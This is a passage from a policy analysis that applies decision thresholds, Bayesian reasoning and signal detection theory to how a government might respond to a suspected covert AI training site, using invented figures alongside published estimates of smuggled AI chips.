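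Much of this is defensible. A nuclear explosion in a city could be so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies an expensive response. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) calculates that a 1 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. Stern and Wiener would add a "catastrophe premium" if people mind one disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. They also point out that people tend to ignore or ridicule unlikely catastrophes until one happens, so a leader who takes them seriously may be correcting a bias. Uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to hold back, because the probability of an attack is always less than one when a state acts before it happens, as Posner (2004) observes in *Preventive War Commentary*.

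The threshold formula gives 1 per cent when the net benefit of a correct response is 99 times the loss from a mistaken one. For a strike on site X, compared with sanctions and assuming no risk of war, this would require the violation to cause a loss of 134,000 units, or 134 times the original figure. Someone who thinks a covert AI project could end in human extinction may not find that excessive.

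But the doctrine ignores the harm a response can do. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books, 2008), a review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this the doctrine's main problem. He writes that in Iraq, the attempt to avert one possible catastrophe brought tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and a civil war. Stern and Wiener are a little more forgiving of the original decision. They think even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified action if the likely harm had been small, but that careful analysis beforehand could well have shown it was not.

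The doctrine can contradict itself once a government counts catastrophes on both sides. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed rival carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, and there is also a 1 per cent chance that site X will produce an uncontrollable model. Ministers who must treat both as certainties are forbidden to strike and also required to. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* argues more generally that risks lie on all sides, so a government that tried to be cautious about all of them would have to forbid every step, including doing nothing. The rival can follow the doctrine too, and Healy's *Invading the Moon* (2004) repeats the worry that an adversary who reasons the same way will try to attack first. It also quotes a parody in which a minuscule chance of a moon invasion, multiplied by a nearly unlimited loss, becomes a reason for war.

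A terrible threat also does not make a response effective. Suppose that the violation would cause a loss of 134,000 units but that a strike would avert only 55 per cent of it, because the owners had copied the model elsewhere. The strike threshold would rise from 1 per cent to 7.6 per cent. If the strike averted no more of the loss than sanctions would, it would never be worthwhile, however great the threat. Stern and Wiener thought in 2006 that the Iraq war might not have reduced the risk of such an attack on America or Europe at all.

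The most practical objection is that governments have milder options. In the version of site X where a violation causes a loss of 10,000 units, if the risk of war is left out and p is 1 per cent, an inspection gains 25 units on average, while sanctions lose 10 and a strike loses 506. The government should therefore respond with an inspection. If it faced 100 suspicions of this kind and treated each as a certainty, it could expect to bomb 99 harmless sites to stop one project. It would gain 8,800 units from the correct strike and lose 59,400 from the others.

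Cheney was therefore right that a government need not wait for a preponderance of evidence, and a 1 per cent suspicion was surely enough to justify asking Pakistan to question its scientists. But it is a mistake to conclude that because a suspicion deserves some response, it deserves the one a government would choose if it were certain.

### What to do when ministers dispute the costs

There is no established figure for the harm a covert AI project could cause, and even the list of harms to count is open to dispute. Stern and Wiener suggest comparing four things: how much a response reduces the risk it targets, any side benefits, its direct costs, and the new risks it creates. They don't expect precise totals, but they want to make sure officials haven't left out something important, such as the chance of retaliation.

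The next step is sensitivity analysis, which means replacing single figures with ranges to see whether the answer changes. For site X, the two most disputed numbers are the harm from the violation and the average harm from the war that a strike might start. This table shows how probable a violation must be for a strike to be better than sanctions, for several combinations of those numbers.

| Cost of an unanswered violation | No risk of war | Risk of war costs 500 | Risk of war costs 5,400 |
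|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.5% | never | never |
| 10,000 | 12% | 24% | never |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 15% |

The lowest threshold is 1.3 per cent, while at the other extreme no probability is high enough, so a single recommended figure will be little help to ministers who disagree this much about costs. Agreeing on a range of costs can sometimes be enough to decide, however. If p is 10 per cent and everyone agrees that the violation would cost 10,000 or less, a strike is wrong in every case.

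Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when officials know the range of a quantity but not how likely each value is. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can go ahead without knowing more. The same method works for site X. With p at 30 per cent and no risk of war, a strike beats sanctions only if the violation would cause more than 3,500 units of harm. With p at 50 per cent, the threshold is 1,700. Ministers then need to agree only on whether the harm would be above or below the threshold.

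Sunstein admits that break-even analysis fails when the range is enormous, and uses AI as an example. He asks whether the probability that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a sound basis for an answer. When people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

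One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it is reasonable when the worst case is much worse than the other outcomes and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. It works poorly when avoiding the worst case requires a large sacrifice or creates new dangers, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state does both.

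Minimax regret is often more useful. Regret means the gap between what a government gets and what it could have got if it had known the facts. Officials find the largest regret each response could bring, then choose the response for which it is smallest. The method needs no probabilities, but that can be dangerous. If a violation causes a loss of 10,000 units and there is no risk of war, the largest possible regret is 600 for a strike and 3,860 for sanctions. The method would therefore favour a strike even on a 1 per cent suspicion, as Cheney's doctrine does.

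Analysts can at least estimate p, so it makes more sense to keep it and apply the method only to the disputed costs. The following table does this for p = 30 per cent.

| Response | Regret if the violation costs 1,000 | Regret if it costs 10,000 | Regret if it costs 10,000 and a strike risks war (5,400) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 2,220 | 1,440 | 2,220 |
| Inspection | 5 | 1,325 | 545 | 1,325 |
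| Sanctions | 0 | 780 | 0 | 780 |
| Strike | 300 | 0 | 4,620 | 4,620 |

Sanctions have the smallest maximum regret. They are the best choice in two of the three scenarios and tolerable in the third. But if someone deletes the scenario with the risk of war, the largest regret from a strike falls to 300, and a strike then has the smallest maximum regret. Officials using this method should therefore debate the list of scenarios before they look at the results, and should let opponents of the favoured response add scenarios.

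Expert elicitation can narrow the ranges. An organiser asks specialists separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate of each quantity, shows them one another's reasons, and asks again. The organiser can also include questions with known answers and give less weight to specialists who turn out to be overconfident. It is best to divide the harm from a violation into parts and estimate each separately, because an expert on machine learning may know how dangerous a model could be but not how a rival's generals would react to a bombing. Officials can also learn about their own priorities through exercises. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States hold one to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.

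Surveys of AI researchers are a rougher substitute, and the resulting threshold depends heavily on which survey officials pick. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, while an earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. They use 15 per cent in their model. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause 20,000 units of harm, that site X matters only because it might cause one, and that a strike carries no risk of war. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe then gives a strike threshold of 67.5 per cent, a 15 per cent chance gives 34 per cent, and a 31 per cent chance gives 19 per cent. These thresholds may be too low, because the surveys cover AI in general. The added danger from one hidden training run could be far smaller, especially if other companies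 were about to train similar models openly.

### Why views on AI risk matter more than the intelligence

Two ministers might read the same report and accept its estimate that p is 30 per cent. One sees AI as an industrial race and puts the harm from a violation at 1,000 units. The other fears that people could lose control of the model and puts it at 10,000. Neither expects the rival to retaliate. By the formula, the first minister should choose sanctions and the second a strike.

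Better intelligence may not make the two ministers agree. The second would still want a strike whether new evidence raised p to 60 per cent or lowered it to 15 per cent. The first would still want sanctions at 60 per cent but would switch to an inspection at 15 per cent. A third minister who agreed with the second about AI, but added the 5,400 for the risk of war, would choose sanctions at every probability from about 3 per cent upwards.

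These figures are invented, and others could make the intelligence look more important. But real opinions about AI differ at least this much. The physicist and arms control analyst Michael Levi made a related point about Iraq in *Uncertainty and WMD* (2004). He argued that even perfect intelligence would not have made the decision on war obvious, and that American politicians were naive to think it would.

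Formal models of the AI race give similar results. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their best choice depends heavily on how bad they think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the value of winning. If they think it would be bad enough, each does best to pause even if the other races. If they think it would be less bad, each may want to pause only if the other does too, or both may race. In another case, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leader in that position would have particular reason to worry about a site X. The rival's view of AI risk therefore affects both how likely it is to cheat and how much the cheating matters.

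Governments may also fear different kinds of defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a model that treats being overpowered by a rival as equal to nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. For site X, a government that mainly fears conquest should ask how much power the new AI model would give its rival. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost. If that is right, a violation that threatens only the balance of power may be closer to 1,000 units than to 10,000.

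Researchers who study preventive war over AI also stress what leaders believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. According to the newsletter Import AI, their paper finds war most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Burdette's work at the low extreme of the published estimates and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the high extreme.

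Intelligence matters most when ministers roughly agree on how bad each outcome would be and p is close to one of the thresholds. If everyone accepted the original figures for site X, a report that raised p from 60 to 75 per cent would change the best response from sanctions to a strike. The analysts would then need to be confident that p was not really 65 per cent, because sanctions would still be the best response at that level.

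## Turning intelligence reports into a probability

To apply the thresholds for the invented site X, a government needs an estimate of p, the probability that forbidden training is taking place there. Analysts have to estimate p from signs that nearly always have an innocent explanation too. How much a sign should change their estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. For example, a large covert AI project would almost certainly need a huge cooling plant, but so would an ordinary data centre, so spotting one raises p only modestly.

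### Signs of a covert AI project and their innocent causes

A gap in chip supply records may be the earliest sign of secret AI development, because someone has to make and sell the chips before anyone can install them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of those may belong to small companies that nobody has tried to list, or may be sitting in warehouses.

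Even smuggled chips may be meant for ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. It also describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

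Satellite images help mainly by showing cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think the images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size can fit into a fairly small building, where large cooling towers look out of place. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Infrared images can also show the heat leaving the site, but a cloud facility gives off the same heat.

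Even at a well-documented site, the purpose can stay uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as site X, yet it marks the presumed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group supplements satellite images with building permits and company disclosures, which an intelligence agency may not have for sites in a rival state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the rapid construction of large commercial sites, so a big new data centre is hardly suspicious in itself.

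Heavy power use has an even wider range of innocent causes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, nearly double the 70 megawatts for the chips alone, because the rest of each server also needs power. It counts only about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also use a lot of power day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, some as large as 500 megawatts.

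Intercepted communications can sometimes reveal what the machines are doing, but the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. An agency listening from outside therefore mostly hears people, and people talk loosely. An engineer's "big run" may be a weather simulation, and a manager who promises a ministry a model to beat the Americans may only want a larger budget.

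Large AI projects need many people, so there could be many informants and whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting builders, maintenance staff or suppliers. They expect automation to shrink these numbers. Honest sources may not know what the chips are for, and others may lie because they have a grudge or want money or asylum. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the story independently.

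### Combining the evidence on site X

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, is the standard way to add evidence to an existing estimate. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

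Suppose that 1 per cent of the large, unexplained industrial sites that the government's analysts look at conceal a covert AI project. That is the prior probability, the figure they start from before counting what they know about site X in particular. They give the images a likelihood ratio of 5, the power use 3 and the human source 4. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the three items are independent, the analysts can multiply the ratios:

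(1/99) × 5 × 3 × 4 = 60/99.

Odds of 60 to 99 are a probability of 60/159, or 38 per cent. That falls in the range for sanctions under the thresholds calculated earlier for site X.

However, the images and the power use may both be evidence of the same thing, that site X is a large data centre. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites conceal a covert AI project. If every covert project needs a large data centre and a fifth of the 9,900 harmless sites are large data centres too, the images leave 100 real projects and 1,980 harmless sites. The ratio is 5 because all the covert sites match the images but only a fifth of the harmless ones do. The ratio of 3 for power means that a third of all the harmless sites draw a similar load, and these include the 1,980 data centres, because data centres use a lot of power. Checking the electricity therefore rules out none of the sites that remained after the images.

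An analyst who multiplies 5 by 3 is assuming that the power check would clear two-thirds of those harmless data centres. Without that mistake, the joint ratio for images and power is 5, and the calculation becomes

(1/99) × 5 × 4 = 20/99,

which is a probability of 17 per cent. The right response is then an inspection. Nothing at site X has changed, and nobody has misread a photograph.

Koopmanschap and Barten call images and power independent, and say that combining them narrows the list of candidates more than either does alone. That is reasonable for judging whether a building contains a data centre, since one method may catch what the other misses. But that doesn't make them independent evidence of a covert AI project. If a fifth of the harmless sites are data centres, even conclusive proof that site X is one can't raise the likelihood ratio above 5.

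The overlap may be only partial, since a long record of steady load through the night might rule out some cloud facilities. To reach the 27.5 per cent threshold for sanctions, the analysts need a total likelihood ratio of about 38, so the power record would have to multiply the ratio from the images by 1.9. They could ask an electrical engineer whether that factor is realistic before anyone debates sanctions.

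### Where the starting probability comes from

The prior matters as much as the evidence, and covert AI projects have no base rate to set it by. This table applies different priors to the same evidence on site X.

| Prior probability | If images and power are independent | If they show the same fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% (inspection) | 2% (inspection) |
| 1% | 38% (sanctions) | 17% (inspection) |
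| 5% | 76% (strike) | 51% (sanctions) |
| 10% | 87% (strike) | 69% (strike) |

The responses are best under the original invented costs, which leave out the risk of war. Two officials could agree on every piece of evidence and still recommend different responses if one thinks the rival cheats constantly and the other thinks it hardly ever does.

Analysts can work out a prior for each place by starting with the whole country. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has exactly one covert AI project of this size, and there are 20 places where it could equally well be, the prior for each place is 1 per cent. They might base the 20 per cent on how much the rival would gain, whether it has the chips and engineers, and how often it has broken other agreements. Each of these is debatable, but officials can debate them separately. Analysts could instead borrow a rate from nuclear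 or chemical weapons inspections. That rate would at least come from real cases, though states may be more or less tempted to hide AI training than weapons programmes.

Whatever the method, the prior must not already include the evidence used to update it. Suppose the 1 per cent was the base rate for large undeclared data centres, as in the example at the start, rather than for unexplained industrial sites. The images and power records would then only confirm that site X belonged in that group. The human source would be the only new evidence, and the probability would be 4/103, or about 4 per cent. Analysts can guard against this double counting by writing down the prior, and the group of sites it applies to, before they open the file on a particular site.

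### How much computing power could be hidden

A government might hope to base the prior on how many chips are missing. The best public estimate of this kind is Epoch AI's, which covers chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A cluster the size of site X would need about 15 per cent of the median.

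Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first is based on reports of chips diverted from legal channels. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the researchers adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

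Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, although a note to the same report gives the upper figure as 60. Its middle value, about 25 per cent, draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply 3 million smuggled H100-equivalents, compared with 375,000 at a rate of 80 per cent.

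The combined range also looks a little too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from its two estimates, which shrinks the range because a high draw from one tends to cancel a low draw from the other. Averaging is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. If one method is wrong and nobody knows which, a fairer range would be roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

For Plan A, its scenario of an American-Chinese deal, the AI Futures Project estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, assuming that China began a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so a deal then would leave room for between 200,000 and 2.8 million hidden ones.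 Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that the two governments could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most of these are in giant data centres and customer records would lead to the others.

This estimate depends on policies that no government has adopted, and members of the project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. It also refers to "unambiguous" evidence, whereas Washington might have plenty of ambiguous evidence about the missing chips, like the government in the site X example.

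A member of MIRI's technical governance team has also guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, while warning that nobody knows. The guess isn't based on a model, but the team member expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and monitoring continues. Even 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at the efficiency assumed earlier.

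None of these figures can serve directly as a prior. If smugglers had sold 660,000 chips in small lots to hundreds of businesses, there might be no covert AI project. Missing chips make a site X possible, and a country without spare chips could hardly have one. But analysts still need evidence that somebody has gathered the chips in one place and is training a forbidden model on them.

### Shared sources and deception

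Reports that seem to confirm one another may have the same origin. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July 2025. American prosecutors later accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI cannot tell how many chips are in both accounts. Adding the two figures could count a shipment twice, and treating the accounts as independent confirmations would exaggerate how much is known.

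The smuggling estimates share a source. In April 2025 an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put smuggling at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This supports Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 less than an independent estimate would, because ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by CNAS and Epoch AI based much of its resale method on the same work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

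At site X, the human source might have heard about the "secret AI hall" from a colleague who had already told another agency. An analyst who received both reports would then have only one witness, so the second report should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. Agencies protect their sources by hiding their identities even from other analysts, which makes it easier to count the same witness twice. Someone with access to both files needs to check whether the reports have the same origin.

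The chance that a source is lying limits how much even a detailed report can prove. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the source at site X would tell this story whatever was in the building, because he or she wants money or works for the rival's security service. If site X is harmless, the analysts would still hear the story at least 25 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot be more than 1/0.25, or 4, however vivid the account is. To raise that limit, the analysts have to make fabrication less likely, for example by asking questions they already know the answers to or by checking details that an outsider could not have guessed.

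A rival may also want others to believe in a project that doesn't exist, perhaps to look stronger or gain something in negotiations. AI could make this deception easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise, and that human sources will matter more as a result. This seems plausible for forged documents and faked messages. But human sources can repeat forgeries they believe, so their reports will need checking too.

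A refusal to answer questions is some evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. But honest governments also have secrets to protect, so a guilty one may be only somewhat more likely to refuse. If it were twice as likely, a refusal would raise the probability for site X from 17 to 29 per cent, just enough for sanctions. A government close to a threshold should therefore consider how innocent states behave before it treats a refusal as proof of guilt.

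### When finding nothing is informative

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability only as far as it would have found something. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is

(1 − detection probability) / (1 − false-alarm rate),

where the detection probability is the chance that the search raises an alarm if the violation is real, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it does so if there is no violation. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a region contains a large hidden data centre. If their search would detect it 90 per cent of the time and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1 per cent. If the search would detect it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 8.2 per cent, and the analysts have learned very little.

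Satellite images are better evidence about large sites than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. If the classifier finds nothing in a region, a site as big as site X becomes much less likely there, while a 2-megawatt site stays about as likely as before. The test included only four sites that small, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public tool. But detection is less reliable when a site's owners are trying to hide it, so a government shouldn't assume a 100 per cent success rate against them.

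Silence from insiders can also be evidence that a project does not exist. If 300 people knew about a project and each independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of telling a foreign government within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 78 per cent. A year without a report would then make the project much less likely. But the people on a secret project rarely act independently. The same security service may have vetted all of them, and if one stays loyal the others probably will too. Most importantly, an agency learns nothing from the silence of a company's staff if it has no contacts among them and no access to the company's communications.

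### Probability and analytic confidence

Once analysts have a probability, they have to pass it on without changing its meaning. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's system of written estimates, discovered in 1951 how badly words can convey a probability. The estimators had agreed to write that a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

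The United States and Britain now assign numerical ranges to the words their intelligence analysts use for probability. The American scale is in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The British scale, the probability yardstick, leaves gaps between most of its terms so that analysts don't argue over a single percentage point. These are the ranges from the 2015 American text and from the yardstick as British officials used it in the early 2020s.

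| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

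These scales prevent the worst misunderstandings, but their ranges are too wide for a decision like the one on site X. An American analyst would call a violation "unlikely" at either 38 or 22 per cent, although the first figure justifies sanctions and the second only an inspection. "Likely" covers both sides of the 67.5 per cent threshold for a strike. A minister who hears "unlikely" might also conclude that nothing needs doing, which would be wrong in both cases. It is better to give the number next to the word.

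Some officials worry that numbers make shaky judgements look scientific. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in 2017 with survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. But when people estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. Numerical estimates therefore seem to help ministers, but agencies should track how accurate their analysts' past estimates were.

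Analytic confidence is how well founded an estimate is, whatever the probability. Under ODNI's directive, analysts may base their confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. They may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse "we have high confidence" with "it is very likely". An analyst could have high confidence that the chance of a violation is 10 per cent, having studied many similar sites, or low confidence that it is 80 per cent.

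The American rules exist partly because earlier estimates used such language without explaining it. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, cites the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons as one example. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. The amended directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also requires annual training in the standards.

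### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CIA officers had followed a courier there and suspected that Osama bin Laden was inside, but they had no clear photograph of him. According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent. Most others at the agency put it at about 80 per cent, and its deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60. Sceptics said 40 or even 30 per cent. Obama concluded that the chance was about 50–50, and later told Bowden that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty".

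Friedman and Zeckhauser used the episode in a 2015 article to argue that a range of estimates can always be condensed into a single probability. Obama could have weighted each estimate by how much he trusted the person who gave it, instead of retreating to 50–50 because his advisers disagreed. With equal weights, 95, 80, 60 and 40 average 69 per cent. If these had been estimates for site X, sanctions would have been the right response at 50 per cent, while 69 per cent would have been just enough for a strike.

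Averaging advisers' estimates makes most sense when they have seen the same evidence but weigh it differently. It can mislead when their evidence differs: if each of four analysts had had a separate, reliable sign of bin Laden's presence, the combined probability should have been higher than any of their individual estimates. Ministers should therefore ask why the estimates differ before averaging them.

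Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove that 95 per cent was the right estimate, since events with a 40 per cent chance often happen. By Bayes' rule, the outcome favours the analyst who said 95 over the one who said 40 by a ratio of only 95 to 40, or about 2.4. It would take many more cases to show which was the better judge.

Confidence still matters after a range has been reduced to one number. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it is most useful as a guide to how much the probability might move if new information arrived. A government that has to decide tonight should respond the same way to a well-founded 17 per cent and a shaky one, because the expected gains and losses are the same. If it can wait, the difference matters. Suppose that an inspection of site X would raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if there were a violation and 5 per cent of the time if there weren't. An alarm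 would raise the probability from 17 to 76 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to 4. If the analysts had already studied the site so thoroughly that they could learn little from any inspection, the probability would barely move either way and the visit would be a waste of effort.

In 2018 the same two researchers proposed splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. They tested the idea in two survey experiments. In one, national security professionals judged hypothetical high-stakes decisions, and each part affected their judgements in a different way. In the other, people with little experience of estimating probabilities made political forecasts and could consistently tell the three parts apart. Surveys can't show how ministers would behave in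 a real crisis, but the results suggest that the single label "low confidence" leaves out distinctions people can use.

A report on site X could make those distinctions in a few lines. It might put the probability of a violation at 17 per cent and explain that the only evidence of training comes from a human source, who may be lying. It could add that other analysts' estimates range from 4 to 38 per cent, depending on how they count the images and power records, and that an inspection would probably settle most of the disagreement.

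## Choosing how sensitive a monitoring system should be

In the site X example, analysts already suspected one place. More often, a government would have to watch hundreds of large sites and pick out a few for a closer look. If analysts pick out too many, they will spend most of their time on harmless cloud facilities, but if they pick out too few, they may miss a real covert AI project. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US-China AI dialogue has no verification mechanism. International inspectors therefore won't help for now, and each government has to rely on its own satellites, signals interception and other tools, which negotiators call national technical means.

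### How the alarm level trades one error for the other

A monitoring system might combine satellite images, power use and chip shipments into a suspicion score for every large industrial site in a rival state. Covert AI projects would tend to score higher than harmless sites, but the scores would overlap, because a busy commercial data centre can look more suspicious than a carefully hidden project. Officials would have to choose an alarm level, the score above which analysts investigate. Lowering it would catch more real projects but also raise more false alarms.

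Engineers developed signal detection theory, which deals with such choices, for radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise. They plotted the detection probability against the false-alarm rate for every possible alarm level. The resulting line is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, and rises to the top right, where it sounds for every site. A worthless system has a straight diagonal line, so if it catches 30 per cent of real projects, it also flags 30 per cent of harmless sites. A good system's curve bulges towards the top left corner, where a system would catch every real project and raise no false alarms.

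Changing the alarm level reduces missed violations only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse, while better evidence can reduce both. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, so inspectors who saw only that stage would have had to accuse both missiles or clear both. Instead, they measured the missiles' neutron emissions, which differed.

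In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found a way to choose a test without knowing the base rate or how much harm each kind of error would do. The user sets the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, then picks the test with the highest detection probability at that rate. They proved that the best test raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off. This could suit governments that disagree about the danger of AI but can agree on how many false alarms their analysts have time to investigate. However, a rate that sounds low can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when there are many sites. A rate of 5 per cent would produce, on average, one false alarm among 20 harmless sites and 250 among 5,000.

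### Screening 500 sites for one violation

Suppose the rival state has 500 large sites, one of which hides a covert AI project. The monitoring system has a detection probability of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. (These figures are as invented as those for site X.) About 25 of the 499 harmless sites will set off the alarm, and the real project will do so nine times out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that any given alarm is right is

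0.9 / (0.9 + 24.95) = 3.5 per cent.

A minister told that the system "catches 90 per cent of violations" could easily misread this as meaning that nine alarms in ten are real. Under the original costs for site X, a 3.5 per cent probability of a violation is enough to justify asking for an inspection, which requires 1.7 per cent, but is far below the 27.5 per cent required for sanctions.

The next table shows other alarm levels for the same system. It assumes that the scores of harmless sites and covert projects form two bell curves of equal width, with peaks 2.9 standard deviations apart. The last column uses the original figures for site X, where inspecting a real project gains 295 units and inspecting a harmless site loses 5.

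| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | False alarms among 500 sites | Chance that an alarm is right | Average gain from inspecting every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 50 | 1.9% | 31 |
| 5% | 90% | 25 | 3.5% | 141 |
| 1% | 73% | 5 | 13% | 189 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 0.5 | 47% | 126 |

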